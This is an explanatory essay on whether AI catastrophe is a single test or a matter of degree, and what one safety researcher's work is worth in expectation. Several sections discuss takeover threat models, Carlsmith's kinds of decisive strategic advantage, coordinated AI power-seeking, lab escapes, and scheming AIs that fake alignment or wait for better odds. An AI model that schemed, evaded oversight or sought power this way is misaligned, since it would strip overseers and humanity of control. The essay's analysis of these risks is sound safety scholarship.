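# AI Catastrophe as a Single Event or a Matter of Degree

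## What do the pass-or-fail and graded pictures claim, and what is the inefficacy problem?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field disagree about what form the worst harm would take. Some expect a single decisive test, in which humanity either keeps control of very capable AI systems or loses nearly everything of value in its future. Others expect losses of many sizes, or a long run of risky occasions, each with some chance of going badly. The disagreement is partly about what to predict, but it also affects how much one person's work seems to be worth.

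A researcher who has spent a year testing AI models for deceptive behaviour might ask whether her work can change anything. She has about 1,100 colleagues in the field, according to a September 2025 count cited in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), though the post's author, a first-year student, has since warned that some of its numbers are probably wrong. The two pictures of AI catastrophe suggest different answers, both too hasty. If catastrophe is a single test, her year seems to matter only if humanity would pass with it and fail without it, which is unlikely. If the harm comes in degrees, her year might make it slightly smaller whatever everyone else does. Explaining what these answers miss requires some definitions.

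### Existential catastrophe and disempowerment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual definition of the largest losses. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts a risk as existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for Convergence Analysis). For most purposes, both definitions mean human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

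Humans could survive an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a superintelligent AI that takes all power from humans and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive much as people now conserve giant pandas. Bostrom's example is a rich and technically advanced civilisation of machines without conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

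Disempowerment, by contrast, means that humans lose some or all of their ability to steer their own future, whether or not they survive. The humans in the panda example have lost all of it. If a government hands its benefit decisions to software that no official can overrule, some people lose part of that ability, but nobody would call that alone an existential catastrophe.

It is hard to say how much must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. One definition that Greaves (2023) examines in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning its value averaged over the ways things might go. She suggests reading "large fraction" as 90 per cent and adds that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. So a yes-or-no term can describe a loss that varies by degree, and someone who talks of "avoiding existential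 catastrophe" has not yet said that the possible outcomes are all-or-nothing.

Safety effort is all the work, money and rules that go into reducing AI risk. The researcher's year of work is one small part of it.

### Three pictures of the risk

On the pass-or-fail picture, AI risk is the risk of one outcome that humanity either avoids or suffers in full. Ord thinks of existential catastrophe in general as "a single decisive event", a phrase that Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as typical of the conventional view. People usually support this picture by arguing that an AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it would succeed in taking over if it tried.

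On the graded picture, AI could cause losses of many sizes, so people can prevent more or less of the loss. MacAskill (2025) holds a long-run version of this view in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*. He thinks that even if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been, so a great deal can still be won or lost after survival is secure.

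The many-events picture spreads the risk over many separate occasions, such as successive deployments of new AI systems. Risk in civil aviation is spread the same way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk that an engine failure ends in a fatal crash at no more than about one in a million flights, and airlines make millions of flights a year. Bostrom describes a grimmer version for technology in general, in which humanity keeps drawing inventions from an urn and may one day draw a black ball, an easily made means of destruction with no effective defence. Each draw is pass or fail. The many-events picture is compatible with either the pass-or-fail or the graded picture, because it concerns how many tests there are, not what each one puts at stake.

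### Outcome, path and loss curve

People who call AI risk "binary" may be talking about the value of the possible outcomes, meaning that they are either very good or very bad with little in between. They may be talking about the path, meaning that the loss arrives all at once rather than step by step. Or they may be talking about the loss curve, which is how the loss from AI changes as total safety effort grows (philosophers call this a harm function). A loss curve can drop sharply at a threshold, the amount of effort at which an outcome switches from bad to good, or it can slope down gently. People often answer these three questions together, but the answer to one does not settle the others.

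An all-or-nothing outcome can arrive slowly. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" route to existential catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI-driven manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance wear down democratic institutions, markets and public trust over years. Once these are fragile enough, a fairly modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until civilisation collapses, as permanently as it would after a takeover.

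A sudden event can also leave open how good or bad the outcome will be. Suppose one person seizes permanent control of the world in a day. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. They use this case to argue against what they call Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at very high value.

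Suppose there are only two outcomes, and humanity gets the good one if total safety effort reaches a threshold. If everybody knew that the threshold was exactly 50,000 researcher-years, the expected loss would stay flat up to that point and then drop all at once, and the 20,000th year of work would be worthless unless 30,000 more followed. But nobody knows where the threshold is. If, for illustration, it is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 100,000 researcher-years, then each additional year in that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The expected loss therefore falls in a straight line, even though the actual loss will be everything or nothing.

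The line need not be straight. One comment on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) objects to dividing the field's total chance of success evenly among its members, because 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would. If so, the curve flattens as the field grows, and the next person to join contributes less than the average member does.

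Even when outcomes are a matter of degree, an effort to improve them can face a sharp threshold. For example, a law that keeps human judges in charge of the courts may pass or fail by one vote in a parliament. The law protects only one portion of human control, but the campaign for it secures either that whole portion or nothing.

### The inefficacy problem

The researcher's doubt is an instance of an older puzzle, the inefficacy problem, which is the worry that many acts together matter while no single one makes a difference. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) begins with the example of voting. A good candidate beats a bad one only if a great many people vote for her, but one ballot does not decide a large election, so it is hard to say what any one voter achieves. Household emissions and meat-eating raise the same worry. The problem is most awkward for act-consequentialists,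 who judge an act entirely by the difference it makes to outcomes. Most other people face it to some degree too, because they think both that they ought to join in collective efforts and that it matters whether their joining changes anything.

Venkatesh first argues that some of the worry rests on a mistake. People conclude that their actions make no difference because the problem will still exist whatever they do. But a problem such as climate change can be more or less severe, and one person's conduct may affect how severe it gets. This correction helps the AI safety researcher if the graded picture is right. On the pass-or-fail picture, there are no degrees of severity for her to affect, so she needs another answer.

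The standard reply to the inefficacy problem is that even a small chance of making the difference counts. If everyone else's votes happen to split evenly, one more vote decides the election. That vote is decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. Nobody can know in advance that their vote will be decisive, but they can weigh the chance. Pulling the trigger of a gun with one loaded chamber is wrong even though the gun will probably not fire, and for the same reason a vote that will probably not decide anything may still be worth casting. The expected difference an act makes is the average of the changes it could make to the outcome, weighted by their probability. If the chance of a tie is one in a million, and the better candidate would leave five million people $100 better off each, a vote for her is worth $500 in expectation.

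The same calculation can be done for the researcher. With the invented threshold above, her year of work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive, so if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the year saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Bostrom also counts people who could live in the future. He starts from a conservative estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives are still possible on Earth, and calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That figure assumes that a possible future life counts for as much as a present one, which many people reject. The researcher's work could also do harm. One reader of the student's post argues that much past safety research did so, because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. If she takes that argument seriously, her estimate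 has to include the cases where her work makes catastrophe more likely.

Even where the sign is right, the reply can fail if the act is too small to trigger anything. Julia Nefsky, its most prominent critic, adapts a case from Derek Parfit in which ten thousand men lie in a desert in painful thirst, and ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will share it out equally among the men. All the pints together would relieve them, but one pint gives each man only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little to feel. Nefsky holds that no single pint has any chance of pushing the men over a threshold into feeling better, because such thresholds are vague. Her opponents answer that if one more drop never makes a difference, then by repetition ten thousand drops make none either, which is absurd. This is the ancient Sorites paradox about when grains of sand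 become a heap, and Nefsky responds that everyone faces it, so it does not refute her view in particular.

Venkatesh leaves that dispute open. It probably matters more for AI risk on the graded picture, where a slight loss of human control may be as hard to notice as a drop of water. On the pass-or-fail picture, the question is whether an AI system seizes power, which is less vague than how thirsty someone feels.

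Venkatesh's main point is that an act can have a large impact and still make no difference, because somebody else would have done the same. This is pre-emption. In an example from Bernard Williams, a chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical weapons and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. Even if the research has terrible effects, George's acceptance makes no difference to them, provided that the other scientist would do equivalent work. Averaging over possible outcomes does not change this, since George does not make the bad outcome any more likely. Similarly, a safety researcher's good work makes no difference if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken her job.

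George's case depends in large part on certainty that somebody else would do the work. If that is only likely, the expected difference shrinks in proportion but does not vanish. The student's calculator treats 30 per cent of a new safety researcher's output as a real addition, which would reduce the 80,000 lives to 24,000. The 30 per cent is, by the author's own account, a judgement call. The post's evidence for it is that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. It is not obvious whether this means that good researchers are scarce or that more and more applicants are waiting for each job.

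The remaining problem is that a person's chance of making a difference can be so small that some people would ignore it. The thought experiment called Pascal's mugging gives them a reasonable motive. A stranger demands a wallet and promises an unimaginably large benefit in return. If tiny probabilities of vast payoffs always count in full, it seems that the victim should hand the wallet over. AI safety advocates often reply that their case is different because the probability of catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why this reply fails. The relevant probability is that this person's act averts the catastrophe, which can be minute even when the catastrophe itself is as likely as not. Thornley nonetheless thinks the personal chance is high enough to act on.

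One way to resist the mugger is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero, a policy Kosonen (2023) examines in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. According to a forum summary of that paper, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old dies on a given day, which most people disregard. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives a model, which it calls "extremely naive and simple", that assumes an AI existential risk above 20 per cent. In that model, one additional safety career lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 in a million, or about 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's cut-off but above Condorcet's. One year of a ten-year career lowers it by about 1 in 200,000, which is below both. Condorcet's cut-off would therefore count the career but ignore each of its years,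 which makes this kind of rule look unreliable.

Kosonen's objection is similar but concerns many people instead of many years. If an asteroid is approaching and each of many cheap defences has only a tiny chance of stopping it, the cut-off implies that each operator should not launch, even when launching them all would almost certainly work. She suggests that people should consider the probability that the group makes the difference. A commenter on the summary replies that a utilitarian should not do this, because a person can choose only among her own options, and the group's probability does not apply to any of them.

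Airline pilots train for emergencies that most of them will never face, and passengers admire them for it. Any one drill is unlikely to save anyone, but across millions of flights the drills almost certainly prevent some crashes, and everyone can expect the effort to show up in the accident figures. If AI catastrophe is a single pass-or-fail test, safety work cannot build up a record like this, and the whole value of the researcher's year of work depends on a small chance of changing one result.

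## Why might AI catastrophe turn on a single test?

Airlines can also learn from their failures, because investigators are still around to study each crash. People who expect one decisive test of AI think a successful AI takeover would leave nobody able to learn from it.

The best-known proponent of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. He works on alignment, the task of building AI systems whose goals do not lead them to harm people. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time that failure would be unrecoverable.

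### The argument for a single test

The argument has four steps:

1. At some point someone will build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so that it would succeed if it tried to kill all humans or take control from them.
2. From then on, human survival depends on what that AI chooses to do, since nobody could stop it.
3. If it chooses badly, nobody gets to correct the mistake and try again.
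4. Its developers therefore have to get its motives right in advance, and all their evidence comes from AI systems that could not have taken over.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the first two steps in much this way. He thinks the idea of a decisive strategic advantage is useful because it marks the point at which people start to rely on an AI's motives. A hostile AI would lose before that point, but after it people are safe only if the AI is not hostile.

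Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from having only one try at alignment and little time. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. His examples of a dangerous AI include one that could design microscopic machines and pay someone online to assemble the ingredients, and one that could hack enough computers to build a smarter successor on them.

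Yudkowsky argues that if a careful developer declined to build such an AI, others would build it anyway. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. In his view, building a weak and harmless AI does not help because it would not stop them. He thinks humanity will eventually face the test unless the whole world halts progress in both computer chips and algorithms.

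He also thinks that very little lies between passing and failing. He would accept a powerful AI that did its job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks developers who got that far could probably bring the chance below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. On his account, the loss curve stays close to total loss for a long way and then drops steeply.

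That claim does not follow from the four steps, since a mistake that nobody can undo may still be a limited one. The all-or-nothing conclusion also requires the premise that an AI with somewhat wrong goals would destroy nearly everything. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defends that premise in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expects that training will leave an AI caring about odd correlates of whatever its developers rewarded, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and they ended up liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He predicts that the things an AI comes to care about will by default include nothing that people would call good. Someone who finds this too strong can accept that there will be a first critical try and still expect its possible outcomes to vary by degree.

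In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for general readers in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online *Resources for Chapter 10*, which accompany its alignment chapter, "A Cursed Problem", describe the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. A commenter on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their summary of the difficulty, that developers have to align an AI before it can kill them and the alignment then has to hold under different conditions once it can. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the threat may come from one superintelligence or several.

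Ord's "single decisive event" comes instead from the meaning of the word "catastrophe". In the passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he says he uses the word in its usual sense, which excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". An existential catastrophe must be "the point where we failed". On this usage, a civilisation that decays for a century would suffer its catastrophe when it could no longer recover, even if nobody noticed. Ord's definition therefore fits Yudkowsky's picture, but it would fit a slow decline with a point of no return almost as well. It does not support the prediction that one AI will bring about that point.

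### What irreversibility leaves open

Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common and mostly harmless. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because a person who swallows deadly poison does not learn from the mistake. The sip is reasonable because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is also reasonable if existing evidence suggests it has almost no chance of setting off an eruption. A first critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely as well as final.

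People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. They managed the moon landing by practising in safer conditions that resembled the real ones closely enough. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that no such practice will be good enough. That claim is separate from the claim that the test is final, and it needs its own support.

He also argues that a large probability of catastrophe does not by itself show that more safety effort would lower it much. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were less clear, and a careful person put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Every way of doing the experiment might still be safe, or none might be, and then skill would make no difference to the result. AI could be like this in one respect. Researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can gain power later. Ordinary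 training may not produce schemers at all, in which case developers would pass that part of the test without having solved anything. Or it may produce them so reliably that the available methods do not help. The loss curve would be flat in both cases.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

The argument for a single test usually concerns one AI. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs could disempower humanity, and the idea of a test fits some much better than others.

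| Kind of advantage | The situation | What must then happen for humans to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | That agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them do so within that short period |
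| Long-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a set of AI agents all sought power over a long period, even without coordinating | All of them do so at some time in that long period |

Much depends on what counts as one agent. Carlsmith roughly treats copies of an AI as a single agent if they work towards the same goals in the world and come from the same lineage. A million copies of one altruistic AI would count as one agent, but two AIs from different companies would count as two even if they had similar goals.

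**Unilateral advantage.** Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that any single AI will ever be able to take over, and that people should try to make sure none can. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one agent by spreading power widely and continually improving defensive technology. This becomes much harder if one agent can copy and improve itself very quickly, or starts far ahead of its rivals.

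If people do let a unilateral advantage arise, the outcome depends on one agent's choice, which is as close to a single test as AI risk gets. But people may not know when the test is happening, and passing it does not end the danger, because somebody may then build a more powerful AI that could also take over. Carlsmith adds in a note that the ability to take over comes in degrees, because any attempt has some probability of success. For example, one system might have a 5 per cent chance, its successor 30 per cent and the next one 80 per cent. There might be no particular moment when an AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage.

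A **coordination advantage** is harder to avoid, because the obvious defence against one superintelligent AI is to use others. A company facing a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent defender, and a country facing an army run by AI may need one of its own. No single agent can win in such a world, but the attackers and defenders together hold most of the power and could win if they joined forces.

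Carlsmith suggests that other tools could do part of the guarding, including non-agentic AI and technology whose workings humans can verify. People could also deny the agents private channels, so that they could not coordinate even if they were motivated to. He thinks this might work for AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but it looks difficult for highly superintelligent ones. If AI development continues unabated, he considers it likely that some set of agents will eventually have this kind of advantage.

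When a takeover requires many AI agents, humanity loses only if all of them turn against it. Suppose a takeover requires ten agents, and each has an even chance of wanting one. If their motives are independent, all ten will want a takeover in only about one in a thousand cases. If similar training gave all ten the same flaw, the chance could be as high as one in two. The situation is therefore closer to a single test when the agents are more alike.

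Agents can have a **short-term correlation advantage** without ever communicating. One AI might escape from a laboratory and spread through one country's server farms while another, unaware of the first, does the same elsewhere. Carlsmith thinks many agents are very unlikely to act at exactly the same moment by chance, but a war or natural disaster might make a grab for power more promising for all of them at once. One agent's visible attempt might also prompt others to join in for a share of the spoils. He thinks this advantage is even harder to avoid than the advantage from coordination, since blocking the channels between agents would not remove it.

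**Long-term correlation advantage.** If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control before it begins, which they could hardly do within a few days. Carlsmith therefore thinks this advantage is easier to avoid than the short-term kind, but more worrying if it does arise, because even loosely timed attempts would be enough.

By this stage, catastrophe hardly depends on a single test. People can discover an escape, contain it and learn from it, so the outcome depends on whether they repair the damage faster than new failures arrive. Carlsmith says he is stretching the notion of a decisive strategic advantage, since AIs that do not coordinate may have no common strategy. A commenter on his essay goes further, arguing that humans could lose meaningful control even if no AI has such an advantage, because more capable AI tends to displace human control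 in the systems that use it.

### Do lessons from weaker AI carry over?

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that developers will have many tries before the critical one. General-purpose AI systems already exist, and humans are still in charge. If each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can learn which alignment methods fail while the failures are still small. The critical try would then come after many others, and AI systems would probably have done much of the research behind it. One reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, expects AI services to be numerous, modular and each only slightly more powerful than what came before, so "there will not be one alignment problem, but many". He compares the work to engineering cars and skyscrapers. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from failures short of disaster, for example by catching an AI trying to take over.

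Soares gives an analogy. Someone considering making Bob dictator of a country might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his position. The trial is weak evidence, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up or deny him the job, and he can't send the army to intimidate parliament as a real dictator could. Similarly, an AI that behaves well while its developers can shut it down has not shown what it would do if they could not.

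Soares allows that a good scientific theory of how AIs think might help developers predict what an AI would do with real power, but argues that they would still be relying on a new theory in untested conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, but it would give wrong answers to an engineer trying to send cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light. The warning signs were small, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not show up in weaker systems at all. For example, an AI has to be quite capable before it can see that looking aligned would help it deceive its developers.

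The two sides seem to disagree mainly about the gap between the strongest AI that could not take over and the weakest one that could. The reply that there will be many tries is strongest if that gap is small. Soares would say that the size of the gap is not the main problem, because the AI on the far side has the option of taking over, which no earlier AI had. If, as Carlsmith remarks, the chance of success comes in degrees, an AI with a small chance might gamble on it, and people who defeated it would learn something important.

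In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant grants that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come along later and sees this as its best opportunity. That would give people a warning, but he thinks an AI with a chance of 95 per cent or more would still be in a significantly new situation. Failed attempts also reveal only the AIs that are willing to gamble. A patient AI waiting for better odds would look the same as an aligned one until it acted.

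Shortly before the book appeared, MIRI published *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction threat from AI. Readers argued about whether it would matter if developers had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before it became clearly superintelligent. One commenter wrote that such a window makes the question much more complicated, and that after working through it he finds a takeover about a third as likely. A 60 per cent chance, for example, would fall to 20 per cent. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone can take the idea of extra tries seriously and still think the danger is large.

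*IABIED Book Review* finds that the book's sophisticated critics mostly dispute its claim that alignment is difficult, and notes that many of the book's recommendations, such as pausing the development of superintelligence, depend on that claim. If alignment were easy, a final test would be no more alarming than the sip of water. The four steps show why an error would be permanent, but not how likely one is. Evidence from weaker systems can lower that probability only as far as it carries over to stronger ones.

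### Four ways to survive

The argument for a single test assumes that somebody will build the dangerous AI and that nobody will be able to stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat both assumptions as open and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
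- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AIs would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They think of these ways to survive as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity survives if at least one slice blocks the danger. They estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying each slice's chance of failing, given that the earlier slices have failed. The table gives the percentages for some of their invented characters. Each percentage under a way to survive is the chance that it works if the ones to its left have failed.

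| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each way to survive differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because each of the four ways faces serious obstacles, and they conclude that the probability of destruction is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance would need to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75 per cent chance to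 get below 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky's argument is a special case of this model. He gives the plateaus little chance, and an AI with a decisive strategic advantage has by definition escaped oversight, so survival depends on alignment. A person who gave alignment a 10 per cent chance and the other three no chance would expect destruction with 90 per cent probability. Giving each of the other three a 20 per cent chance would lower that to 46 per cent. Work on bans or monitoring can therefore matter a good deal even to someone who thinks alignment will probably fail.

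The model still has only two final outcomes, so Cappelen and colleagues have to draw a line between them. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They do not count a world in which AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. A reader who thinks this kind of disempowerment forfeits most of humanity's potential would draw the line elsewhere.

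Their account of oversight also shows how one yes-or-no outcome can depend on many occasions. Over the few thousand years they consider, small risks from many AI systems add up. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 each year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. They also expect AI to gain, from time to time, abilities that existing safety methods cannot handle.

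Safety work that prevents an AI accident could also prevent a ban that the accident would have prompted. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since a given accident may do little to bring about a ban and would harm real people. But they suggest that some safety work should aim to turn accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban.

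### Vredenburgh's objection

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks the model leaves out some kinds of failure. For example, competition with AIs for resources could make human lives so poor, on average, that the result is as bad as extinction. That failure is easy to add to the model's list. Her larger objection is that the model assumes Kasirzadeh's decisive route to catastrophe and overlooks the accumulative one.

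In the model, a technical plateau means survival. Vredenburgh replies that fairly ordinary AI in wide use could still bring about an accumulative collapse. Cappelen and colleagues define a plateau as ruling out AI powerful enough for terrorists or a rogue AI to destroy humanity, but this does not rule out a gradual loss of resilience. Suppose the moderate optimist, who considers a plateau 50 per cent likely, gave such a collapse a 10 per cent chance if one occurred. This would add 5 percentage points to the total risk, raising it from 6.25 to 11.25 per cent.

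Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would provide a warning. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks gradually held less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until it reached a tipping point. If AI weakens institutions in the same way, there may be no moderate accident to learn from or to prompt a ban. Regulators would need something like the stress tests that central banks now use to estimate in advance how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. She accepts that such methods for measuring a society's vulnerability to AI need more work.

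The precautionary principle roughly tells regulators not to choose policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that what it permits depends on how many decisions they consider at once. Each new AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle probably permits it, but all the systems together may carry enough risk for the principle to forbid them. The regulator faces the inefficacy problem in reverse, since no single approval seems to make the catastrophe more likely.

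## If the outcome is pass or fail, can one contributor change it?

A regulator who approves one more AI system and a researcher who does one more year of safety work each make a very small change to a total on which the catastrophe depends. If the outcome is pass or fail, the researcher's year will almost certainly not change it, but that year can still have high expected value as long as nobody knows how much effort is enough.

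### One more unit of effort

Let S be total safety effort, counted in a unit such as researcher-years, and let F(S) be the probability that S is enough to prevent the catastrophe. One more unit raises that probability by F(S + 1) − F(S), which is the probability that the threshold is exactly S + 1 units. The extra unit is decisive only in that case, because humanity would pass without it if the threshold were lower and would still fail if the threshold were higher.

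In a hypothetical example, the effort needed for success is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10,000 units, and current effort is 4,000 units. One more unit raises the chance of success from 40 to 40.01 per cent. If eight billion lives are at stake, that 1-in-10,000 increase saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

The extra unit will make no difference 9,999 times in 10,000, and the same is true of each of the 4,000 units before it. Together, those 4,000 units raised the chance of success from nothing to 40 per cent. Each unit starts from the probability the previous one reached, so their small effects must add up to the whole rise. It is therefore inconsistent to believe that the field as a whole makes catastrophe less likely but that no unit of work changes the probability. Someone can still consistently believe that the useful units are all in the past, or all still far ahead.

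### Effort that is far too low or more than enough

If the threshold for success is certain to be above 8,000 units of safety work, then 4,000 and 4,001 units both fail. If it is certain to be below 3,000, both succeed. In either case, one more unit doesn't change the outcome, so its expected value is zero even with eight billion lives at stake. Someone certain of failure and someone certain of success can therefore agree that further safety work is pointless.

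The pessimists' conclusion that one more contribution can't matter depends on their being certain that the threshold is out of reach. A pessimist might instead put 90 per cent on a threshold far out of reach and spread the other 10 per cent evenly over the range from 1 to 10,000 units. The next unit would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive, which would still save 80,000 lives in expectation if 8 billion were at stake.

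A contributor's chance of changing the outcome depends on the total effort when the test comes, not the total today. A contributor might be sure that the threshold lies between 8,001 and 10,000 units, with each value equally likely, when the total is only 4,000. If she expects the total to reach 9,000 in time, her unit has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being decisive. If she expects it to stop at 7,000, her unit is worthless. What other people do later can therefore raise or lower the value of what she does now.

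This assumes that each unit helps. One reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argues that it is very hard for safety work to have no effect, because even worthless research takes attention away from better research. In reply to a similar worry, the student who wrote the post suggests a 90 per cent chance that safety work lowers the risk and a 10 per cent chance that it raises it by the same amount. In the invented example, that would cut the unit's expected gain from 0.01 to 0.008 percentage points, or 640,000 lives. If the chances were equal, the expected gain would be zero.

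### Counting progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky thinks humanity is so far short of the threshold that its chance of survival is close to zero. In 2022, under the slogan "death with dignity", he advised people facing such odds to measure their work by how much it raises the log-odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2 each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. A project that doubles a very small chance of survival therefore adds about one bit, however small the chance was. The table shows how much one bit changes the probability from different starting points.

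| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 40 million |

Yudkowsky assumes that the chance of survival follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, equal amounts of effort add equal numbers of bits, whatever the current chance of survival. In the invented example, where the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, equal amounts of effort add equal percentage points instead. Counting bits doesn't help if the threshold is certainly out of reach, because the chance of survival is then zero and doubling it changes nothing.

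Switching to log-odds doesn't change how a person ranks her projects if she has one overall probability of survival, because log-odds go up whenever probability does. The ranking can change if she averages bits over several hypotheses. Suppose she gives 90 per cent to a bleak world, where survival has a 0.01 per cent chance, and 10 per cent to a hopeful world, where it has a 50 per cent chance. A project that adds one bit only in the bleak world averages 0.9 bits, and a project that adds one bit only in the hopeful world averages 0.1. But the first project raises her overall chance of survival by 0.009 percentage points, and the second raises it by 1.67.

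Yudkowsky would distrust her enthusiasm for the hopeful world. He argues that people who make one convenient assumption to give themselves something to work on go on to make others, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't theirs. His warning is about how people reason, and it doesn't make the bleak-world project better. He also writes that he worked hardest when he put humanity's chances nearer 50 per cent, where the curve is steepest, as someone counting probabilities would.

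*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* replies to him on psychological grounds. It accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise its log-odds of survival, but it calls talk of a dignified death depressing and doubts that such talk would help. The "outs" in the title are the cards that could still win a losing hand.

### Published estimates

Nobody has measured F for AI safety. The published figures come from multiplying guesses together, so the guesses are worth examining as closely as the results.

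In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) starts from a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within 100 years. She then assumes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least a hundredth of that risk, which reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. Both assumptions come from a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. A $10,000 donation is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so by simple proportion it reduces the probability by 1 in 10 billion. The donor won't know whether the gift falls short of what some project needs or completes it, but on average the proportion holds if expected risk falls roughly linearly with spending over that range.

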